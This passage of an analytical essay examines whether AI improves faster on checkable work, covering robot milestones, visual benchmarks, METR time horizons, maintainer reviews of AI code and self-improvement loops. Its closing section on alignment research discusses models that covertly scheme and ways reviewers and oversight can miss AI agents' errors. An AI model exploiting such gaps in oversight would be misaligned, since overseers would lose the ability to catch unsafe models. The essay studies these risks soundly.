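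Better hardware accounts for some of the gain. 快科技's *荣耀晒闪电机器人最新战报* (2026) lists powerful new joints and liquid cooling among the features of the half-marathon winner, which the Chinese phone maker Honor built. Machines such as motorcycles can outrun people without AI, so a robot's fast time is only partly a measure of AI.

### Laundry and Lego

In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 towels out of 50, taking about 25 minutes on each. This would have met the milestone if only the finished towel mattered, but the 2016 survey also required the robot to be as fast as a shop employee.

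Speed is still the difficulty. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a success rate of 99.5%. At that rate, it would fold a hundred towels in a row without a failure about 61% of the time. It worked at 68% of a person's pace, so its shift produced about as much as 12 hours of human work. That might satisfy a laundry owner, but the robot handled only white towels, while a shop employee also folds shirts and trousers.

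Homes are harder for robots to work in than laundries. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) concluded in October that no robot could reliably do all of a household's laundry work, from carrying the basket to sorting, washing, drying and ironing. Some products rely on hidden human work. DeGeurin notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset remotely controls Neo, a household robot, for some of its chores.

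Even the start of a trial can be hard to date. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported on 7 June that the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots had entered household testing. The next day, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) described the 100-robot trial as planned for the third quarter. The demonstration, in which a robot heated chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes, took place in a model apartment.

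The Lego task has no completion date yet. In the survey, the task was to assemble any Lego set from its printed instructions, using a robot without specialised hardware. In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had two robot arms build Lego models, but the arms worked from computer plans and used a tool made for handling bricks.

### Driving

Whether driving came late depends on how the milestone is defined. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. By February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Remote staff can advise the cars about confusing scenes but don't steer them. Driving without a human in one mapped area therefore came before fluent conversation, but driving wherever a licensed person may drive has not yet been achieved.

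The outcome of one trip is obvious, but whether a car is as safe as a human driver takes an enormous number of trips to establish. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than people. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If r is the death rate per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn), and this falls to 5% when

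n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes less time. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

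### The cost of practice

Roboticists today mostly attribute the delay to the difficulty of collecting data on movement, which is much scarcer than text. A person reading without a break at 250 words a minute would need about 1,700 years to get through the 300 billion tokens that trained GPT-3. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories, has more than a million recorded robot movements, according to The Conversation. If each lasted half a minute, they would total less than a year. The recordings also come from 22 types of robot, and a motion that works for a fixed arm may tip a humanoid over.

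Trial and error is also slow. A robot that folded a shirt every two minutes, around the clock, would make 720 attempts a day. It would need 167 years to match the 44 million games that AlphaZero played to beat the best chess program. A thousand robots could do it in two months, but somebody would have to crumple 720,000 shirts a day. Industrial laundries don't have this problem, because their customers keep sending in more towels to fold.

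Simulation avoids most of these problems where the simulator is accurate, as with running. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained 4,096 simulated four-legged robots at once, and the robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The engineers of Tien Kung Omni, one of the 400-metre winners in August 2026, also trained it with rewards in simulation. They had planned for it to swing its arms like a person, but it learned to hold its hands in front of its face, which puts less load on the shoulder joints. Heat and energy consumption are enough to explain this posture, although Global Times quotes one of the engineers as saying that the robot seems to find it "more comfortable".

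Cloth is much harder to simulate. The pose of a humanoid with 30 joints takes 36 numbers to describe, one for each joint and six for the position and orientation of the body. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points takes 7,500, three for each point, and the points pull on each other whenever a gripper moves one of them. Small errors in the simulated friction or stiffness soon leave the towel in a different shape from the real one.

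A huge amount of simulated practice doesn't always make up for such errors. In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. The real hand completed 60% of its attempts on scrambles that took about 15 rotations to undo, and 20% on the hardest, which took 26. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said that a lack of data had held the work back.

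### Questions about pictures

Some questions about pictures also have answers that a program can check, such as how many mugs are in a photograph. Answering them takes no motors or grippers, so a defender of the common view couldn't set them aside for that reason, as they could all the cases above.

Some visual tasks did fall early. By the end of 2015, a Microsoft program got 3.6% of pictures wrong in the best-known labelling contest, compared with 5.1% for Karpathy, who had tested himself on a sample. The contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs for programs to learn from.

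More than a decade later, models still make mistakes that a child would notice. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of leading systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published that November, measured such failures with 544 questions that people find easy. For example, models have to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

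The team at Google sorted AI mistakes that people had shared on social media into types, then wrote new questions for each type. They kept a question only if it tested a single ability and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that failure by a leading model would look absurd. The finished exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions.

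The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the questions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. All five could solve every family at least sometimes, so they lacked reliability.

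Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That figure depends on how many questions include a picture, and because of the selection rule, the exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A more informative result is that extra time to reason helped the models far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Perception was also the main cause of failure in *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual puzzles. Perception alone caused about 56% of the failures, perception and reasoning together 43%, and reasoning alone 1%.

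Models did worst at counting in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger visual test. Eight models each tried its 2,876 questions three times, and all eight failed every attempt at 461 of them (16%). Among the counting questions, the share was 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which the testers added later, came first or tied for first in 14 of the 21 abilities, so the newest models have probably solved some of the questions that the original eight could not.

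### Clear, or cheap to practise?

The physical and visual cases refute the strong form of the order claim, that a clear criterion is enough for a task to be achieved early. They are weaker evidence against the rate claim, because once robots could practise running in simulation and had bodies that could withstand the strain, their 400-metre time more than halved in a year.

A natural way to fix the rule is to replace "clear" with "easy to practise", meaning that a system can make many quick attempts, start again without help and get an automatic score, as Karpathy's three conditions require. The revised rule correctly orders two tasks that the researchers surveyed in 2016 put in the wrong order. They expected laundry in five and a half years and the race in ten, but the race came first. Simulators for walking robots were already common in 2016, so a forecaster could have applied the revised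 rule then.

The rule does less well over a wider range of tasks.

| Task | Cheap to practise? | When it fell | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | 2016 | Yes |
| Running faster than people | Yes, in simulation | April 2026 | Yes, compared with laundry |
| Folding laundry at a shop employee's speed | No | Not yet | Yes |
| Driving | Partly, in simulation | 2020 in one area; not yet everywhere | Unclear |
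| Conversation | No, since people must judge each reply | November 2022 | No |
| Winning at NetHack | Yes | No win reported | No |
| Counting objects in pictures | Yes, with computer-drawn pictures | Still unreliable in 2026 | No |

Conversation is the easiest exception to explain, because models learned it from records of people talking and hardly needed to practise. A forecaster can allow for this by counting plentiful human records as an alternative to practice that takes few resources. NetHack requires a further condition, that beginners sometimes succeed. Counting is the hardest to explain, because a computer can easily generate a million pictures of mugs, each labelled with the correct number. Perhaps the laboratories have not trained models much on such pictures, or perhaps the skill doesn't carry over to photographs. Either explanation may be true, but a rule that can be amended this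 way after every exception would fit any possible record.

The revised rule is still useful for physical work, where it makes predictions that could fail. Lego bricks are rigid and come in standard shapes, so they should be easier to simulate than cloth, although snapping them together depends on small forces. If so, robots should be able to assemble any Lego set before they can fold any basket of laundry at a shop employee's speed, the reverse of what the 2016 panel expected. The rule also implies that robots should get abruptly better at folding laundry once simulators model cloth well. If robots instead learn to fold by copying thousands of hours of human folding, imitation will explain the success, as it did with conversation.

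## How far checkable work is ahead in 2025 and 2026

Robots' times over 400 metres and models' scores on mathematics tests have both improved quickly, but their rates of improvement can't be compared because one is measured in seconds and the other in points. Testing whether AI improves faster on tasks with clearer criteria requires a common scale, such as the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

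### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for running commands and editing files, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

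p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the agent's time horizon, the task length t at which p is 50%. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. An agent with that β and a one-hour horizon should complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of 12 minutes or less.

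A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

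Time-horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The estimates became less precise in 2026 as models began to complete most of the test tasks. Since May, METR has warned that its task suite can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

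Equal doublings of a time horizon may not represent equal progress, even when they are measured well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. If, over the same period, AI's horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours on checkable work and from 3 minutes to 30 on work that people must judge, the doubling times would be equal even though AI had progressed more on checkable work.

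### Nine benchmarks that could all be scored

In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine benchmarks, to find out whether the trend in software held elsewhere.

| Kind of work | Main benchmarks | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
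| Operating a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving data | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | None |

METR calls the individual results noisy. Often it had only a model's overall percentage on a benchmark, so it assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. Some human times were also rough; for the MATH problems, researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself. The method failed on videos, because models did nearly as well on hour-long clips as on short ones.

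The tasks in OSWorld and WebArena have definite outcomes, but AI's time horizons on them were about 50 times shorter than in mathematics and programming. If horizons double every four months, that is a lag of almost two years (5.6 doublings). OSWorld's designers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. As with robots and pictures, a clear criterion wasn't enough for AI to perform well. It didn't determine how fast AI improved either, since horizons doubled every three months on Mock AIME and every twenty months in driving.

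The comparison can't test the rate claim directly, because every domain in it had a score. METR noted that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and grade, so developers can easily train models on them. METR did not know whether real work lagged behind benchmarks by a constant factor or was improving more slowly. If horizons on real work were ten times shorter but also doubled every four months, real work would always be about 13 months behind, and the rate claim would be false. If they doubled more slowly, the delay would grow every year.

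### The same code, graded by tests and by people

Grading the same work twice avoids comparing different tasks. In August 2025 METR selected 18 jobs from two large open-source software projects. Each had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, or 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried them without seeing the original programmers' tests. It passed all the tests for a job 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

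METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions in full and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the whole task takes.

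Comparing 38% with zero overstates the difference. An acceptable submission had to be free of five kinds of fault, while the tests checked mainly for one. The sample was also tiny. Even if maintainers could accept half of all submissions that pass the tests, four in a row would be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

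METR (2026) corrected most of these weaknesses in a larger study that March. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems with tests. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had each attempted 95 of the problems. About 56% of the attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%.

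METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. So whether a change deserves merging is less clear-cut than whether it passes the tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR found a gap of 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

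Unlike a human contributor, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, and expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults.

This study is one of the few that track both grades over time. The share that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which seems to support the rate claim, though METR calls the evidence weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, the difference falls to 4.1 points among models that were the best of their time, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' grades rose faster than the test scores.

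A gap measured in percentage points can also widen without any decline in the quality of passing code. Test scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted half of the changes that passed, their figure would have risen by about 14 points a year, and the gap would have widened by the same amount. The measured gap widened by less than that, so it gives no reason to think that code quality was falling further behind what the tests measure.

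### A factor of twenty where Greenblatt expected four

Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a much larger difference in April 2026. His *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He thinks the 50% horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and that a factor of well over 100 is plausible. He had expected a factor of four. At the 2025 pace of one doubling every three and a half months, a factor of 20 is a lead of about 15 months, compared with seven months for a factor of four.

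His evidence includes a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself and two projects he tried himself, each of which would have taken people three to thirty years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the models did what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. These are one expert's estimates from a handful of cases, and the largest successes were probably the most likely to attract attention.

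Greenblatt gives two reasons why it helps so much when work is easy to check. Developers can use the checks to train models and to compare one version with another. The model can also use them while it works, by writing a set of tests and then correcting its program until it passes.

Suppose a project has 100 steps, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the project, the model succeeds about 0.6% of the time. Now suppose a test catches every mistake, and the model gets up to three independent tries at each step. It then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the project length at which it succeeds half the time rises from about 14 steps to about 5,500. The model is no more accurate on any single try, so a modest advantage like the chance to retry can produce a very large difference in time horizon.

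The factor of 20 comes from comparing two groups of tasks that both have clear success criteria, since METR's own tasks also have automatic checks. Greenblatt distinguishes three kinds of task: those the model can easily check itself, those only the developer can easily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If he is right, most of the advantage comes from the model checking its work as it goes, because developers can train on both of the first two kinds.

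Being easy to check was also not enough when the work needed new ideas. Greenblatt gave the models an easily checked AI research problem, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The models made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, compared with months' worth on the software projects. They mostly adjusted details and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

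### Long tasks that divide into short ones

One objection is that these projects are not really long tasks. A person rebuilding a program from a reference copy can pick one failing test, look up the correct behaviour, fix it, and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Someone else can then pick the next failing test without knowing the whole project. A large team could finish the job this way even if each person stayed for only a few days, though it would probably also produce code that is hard to maintain. If we measure a task by the shortest time each person could stay with the team still able to finish, the AI's horizon might be a few days or a week, rather than the months given by the ordinary measure.

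Greenblatt finds this reasonably likely. He replies that a week on the new measure would matter far more than a week on the old one, because a system that can do any week-long piece of a divided project can finish some very large projects.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reached the same difficulty after her own forecast failed. In January 2026 she had estimated that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by December. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she observes that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, while a project that takes years can nearly always be split into parts. She compares such projects to a school test of a hundred questions, which is a hundred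 separate tasks of thirty seconds each.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Most large software projects fall somewhere between a set of separate short tasks like this and a single long task that can't be divided. Time horizons on checkable work may grow very fast from now on, partly because tasks beyond a certain length stop getting harder in proportion to their length.

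Checking is still part of the explanation, despite this objection. The imagined team can work without understanding the whole program only because the tests catch its mistakes. Good tests help make the work divisible, so an equally large project without them would be harder to split up.

### Research work inside the companies

Most of the work that researchers at AI companies give to agents has no ready-made test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, measures how the company's staff use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours. By then, METR's suite no longer had tasks long enough to measure the best models.

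*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' figures with horizons on METR's scale at 80% success. The METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

This is the most direct support for the rate claim so far, but it depends on an extrapolation. METR had not measured such long horizons, so Naam used estimates that convert models' scores on other benchmarks into METR's scale. The two groups of tasks in his ratio also differ in more than how they are checked. A company's researchers work with years of shared context, while METR's tasks are self-contained. As agents improve, people probably also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the internal success rate.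 In the spring, Greenblatt had guessed that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and he saw no sign that this difference was growing rapidly. His guess was for 50% success, so it can't be combined with Naam's ratio to show a trend.

METR tried to measure judgement in its update of 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks than before and added some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than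 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that models of late 2026 are behind on judgement, but they reveal little about how fast the models are catching up. Each model is judged either "useful" or "not useful", and every model so far has scored zero. A model that had nearly succeeded would get the same score as one that had made no progress.

### Fifty-five loops in 22 domains

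If checks speed up improvement, systems that improve themselves should appear mostly where checks are easy. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 45 such systems published between 2022 and August 2026. Each system had to read the results of its own work, use them to change its training data, surrounding software or model, and start the next round from the changed version. The paper counts 55 of these loops across 22 domains and ranks the domains by how people check work in them.

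| Rank | How people check the work | Domains | Loops | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 | 92 |
| 2 | Simulation | 2 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 | 59 |
| 4 | An experiment with an instrument | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| 5 | Experts' judgement | 6 | 1 | 72 |

All but two of the loops are in the first three ranks. The rank correlation between the difficulty of checking and the number of loops is −0.75. Domains where AI is more capable also have more loops, with a correlation of 0.64, so Tan and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. When they held capability fixed, the correlation between difficulty of checking and loops was still −0.67. When they held difficulty of checking fixed, the correlation for capability fell to 0.45, which is not statistically significant. They conclude that verification, more than capability,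 decides where self-improvement happens.

Their coding choices make this less certain. They ranked each domain by a benchmark of its professional practice, but mostly measured ability by exams. The scores for history, philosophy, economics and health come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answering multiple-choice questions, while the score for software engineering comes from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. In the six fields where Tan and colleagues compared exam-like tests with tests closer to practice, scores on the practical tests were 35 to 83 points lower. A model that answers 70% of philosophy questions correctly may still be very poor at philosophical work, so low ability could also explain why nobody has built a loop there.

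The sample is also small. Only 17 of the domains have an ability score, so the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.45 runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.77. With an interval that wide, ability could matter as much as checking.

The inclusion rule also favours checkable work, because a system needed a numerical result on a named benchmark. When the researchers enlarged the collection in August, they added four domains for new systems, all with work that was easy to check. The only loop in law classifies criminal charges, which has an exact answer, so it is hardly an exception. Still, none of the 33 loops added that month came from the two hardest ranks, though some could have.

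The mapping is therefore good evidence of where researchers choose to build these systems, but it doesn't measure how fast AI improves in each domain. If the loops work well, their concentration in software and mathematics is a reason to expect those rates to differ more later.

### What the long benchmarks leave out

Checkable work has a large lead, but the evidence that the lead is growing is much weaker, partly because nobody has a long record for work that is harder to check. People compare a measured trend in software with their own daily impression of how models handle open-ended requests, and that impression can stay at "still not good enough" for years while the output improves.

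Benchmarks tend to leave out work without clear success criteria because grading it takes so much effort. One rule of thumb is that all the grading a task ever receives should take about as much effort as having a person do the task once. If each grading takes 5% of that effort, the rule allows 20 gradings, enough for three models at METR's six attempts per model.

Leaving out hard-to-grade tasks matters more as tasks get longer. A ten-minute programming job usually has a definite goal, while months of work normally include deciding what to build and whether it is worth finishing. Month-long tasks with automatic tests are therefore less typical of month-long work than ten-minute tasks are of ten-minute work. The omission can hide a gap between checkable and hard-to-grade work as easily as it can create one, because long time horizons measured this way overstate what models can do in an ordinary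 job.

METR points out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. An automatically graded benchmark would therefore have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating what models can do.

A faster way to grade work without clear success criteria is to ask someone who has just done it. An engineer saves a copy of a project before starting a task, writes down what they intend to do, and then does it. An AI model turns the notes into full instructions, and an agent attempts the same task from the saved copy. The engineer already knows the problems and can quickly say whether the agent's version could replace their own. This would extend measurement to more ordinary software work, but probably not to strategy documents or exploratory research, where the person who did the work may not know for years whether it was any good.

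### One experiment, twelve models, fourteen requirements

Pass-or-fail grading can hide progress even on a task with a clear criterion. In 2026 a researcher tested this by asking 12 OpenAI models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Each model had three attempts.

The paper proposes that two AI systems debate a question while a weaker judge decides who is right. In its experiment, the judge is a small neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels of a small picture. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels until six are showing, and the judge then picks the winner. The debaters choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Go programs use. A correct reproduction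 needs both the trained judge and the debating game.

The researcher broke this down into 14 requirements and counted how many each attempt met.

| Models | Typical result |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Began a digit classifier and soon lost its way |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined a classifier correctly, but failed on the six-pixel training or let the debaters play at random |
| GPT-4 | Got neither the judge nor the game right |
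| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | Left empty placeholders for the hardest parts, or got the search wrong |
| o1 | Built a genuine search and debate in one attempt of three |
| GPT-4.1, o3 | Mostly correct, with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Reproduced most of the experiment in most attempts, and in all three by GPT-5.6 |

One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign. A pixel that helps the honest debater hurts the liar, so the program has to reverse the sign of a position's value on the liar's turns. Without the reversal, the liar also looks for pixels that reveal the truth, and the two debaters cooperate instead of competing.

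On a pass-or-fail test, nearly every attempt before GPT-5 fails, and the ability seems to arrive all at once. But the number of requirements met starts rising years earlier, with GPT-3.5. Simple arithmetic produces this pattern. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all of them is that probability to the fourteenth power. That chance is 0.006% at 50% per requirement, 4% at 80%, 23% at 90% and 87% at 99%, so a model could improve from 50% to 80% on every requirement and still fail almost every time.

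The same arithmetic applies to METR's review of 15 submissions, where any one of five kinds of fault was enough for rejection. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds, so a later model could remove two kinds from each and still score zero.

The researcher also argues that the job would have looked uncheckable in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for a check to distinguish between them. Training on checked outcomes has the same difficulty when every attempt fails. But this fits poorly with the rest of the result, in which the list of requirements did separate GPT-3.5 from the models that followed it. A check with partial credit could therefore have worked early on, although a pass-or-fail check would not have been useful in 2023.

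The experiment has serious limits as evidence about hard-to-grade work. It covers one job and 36 attempts in all. The original paper is well known, and later models may have been trained on other people's code for it, in which case some of the improvement is memorization. The requirements came from someone who already knew what a correct answer looked like.

That last condition is the hardest to meet elsewhere. The 14 requirements exist because the 2018 paper defines the right result, and anyone who reads the code carefully can tell whether a minus sign is missing. The experiment shows that steady progress is possible during a run of failures. But where experts disagree about what success would be, they would also disagree about what counts as getting closer, so the experiment can't show that progress is happening on that kind of work.

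The method may partly work for some judgement tasks. METR's staff could grade an AI-designed test on whether it runs without errors, whether it measures the intended skill and whether a model can cheat on it, then track each grade across successive models. They would still have to decide whether the test is worth running, because a test could meet all three criteria and still measure something nobody needs to know.

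## What the record implies for forecasting alignment research

Alignment research includes work that a program can grade and work that perhaps nobody can grade in time. A team studying whether a model lies has to write code for a test and train the model until its score improves. The team also has to decide whether lying is the best thing to study, judge whether the test detects lies, and help decide whether the model is safe to release. A bug in the code usually shows up within hours, but a wrong release decision may come to light only when the model does harm.

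| Part of the work | How people can grade it | When they learn the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running a specified experiment | Tests, and comparison with the instructions | Hours to days |
| Improving a metric | The metric itself, on data kept back for the purpose | Hours to days |
| Choosing a direction | Experts' opinions, which often differ | Years, and never for rejected projects |
| Judging whether a proxy measures the real property | Argument, and comparison with other proxies | Perhaps only after a failure |
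| Combining evidence into a safety assessment | Outside review | Perhaps only after a failure |

Researchers can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins. They use honesty tests, probes of the model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models.

These parts overlap in practice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, interpret what it sees and decide how to present it, even though the task seems crisp.

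### The Institute's argument

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's researchers examined a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the alignment research, and each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. They assumed that the agents were not deliberately sabotaging the work. They argued that the plan could still end with people releasing a dangerous model they believed to be safe:

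1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Two of these are deciding what proxies reveal about the model and combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.
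3. People will therefore make errors that reviewers miss, and so will AI systems trained on people's judgements.
4. Reviewers will find the AI systems' errors harder to spot than those of human researchers.
5. In most sciences later work exposes such errors. In alignment, one overoptimistic assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the mistake.
6. Agents must therefore do these tasks well the first time, and training them on reviewers' approval won't achieve this, because reviewers approve some work that is wrong.

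Combining evidence is difficult, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, and each reports a reassuring result that has an 80% chance of appearing if the next model is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. A reader who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent will put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%, because each paper doubles the odds that the model is not scheming, and ten doublings multiply those odds by 1,024.

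Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model also gives the reassuring result 80% of the time. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, and more papers based on the same theory could never bring it below one in six, even if nobody made a mistake in them.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI systems' errors should be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and they produce more research than people can read carefully. Eventually, AI systems' arguments may be too strange for people to follow.

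The argument shows how the plan could fail, but not how likely that is. The paper accepts that many errors in current models' work are fairly easy to catch. Much depends on the fifth step, because people can learn from a mistaken assessment as long as the model they approved is too weak to do lasting damage. That step becomes more convincing as models become more capable.

Companies already write assessments of this kind. Anthropic published its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report with two reviews, without waiting for consensus. The core team largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern they raised, and nobody has a set of known correct answers that could settle the remaining disagreements.

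### Two ways to train for work that people grade badly

One route is generalisation, which means training a model on a related task that people can grade and relying on the skill to carry over. The Institute's example is training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether a model is being honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn only to predict the results of flawed tests. To find out whether the skill has carried over, people have to grade the new experiments, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place.

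Mathematics gives some reason for hope, because models that practised on problems with checkable answers probably carried the skill over to proofs in prose. This suggests that a skill can spread beyond the work a program checks. But mathematicians could grade those proofs, and the case gives no method for confirming that a skill has spread where experts can't judge the result.

The other route is scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise work they can't judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue until their disagreement narrows to one small point that a person can judge. Other methods split a large question into smaller ones and combine the answers.

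Bowkis and colleagues see two unsolved problems with these methods. The first is that some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to a different one. Splitting the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. The second problem is that the answers are probabilities that may share a hidden error, like the ten papers, and no existing method combines them well.

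### Leike's optimism and Pfau's objection

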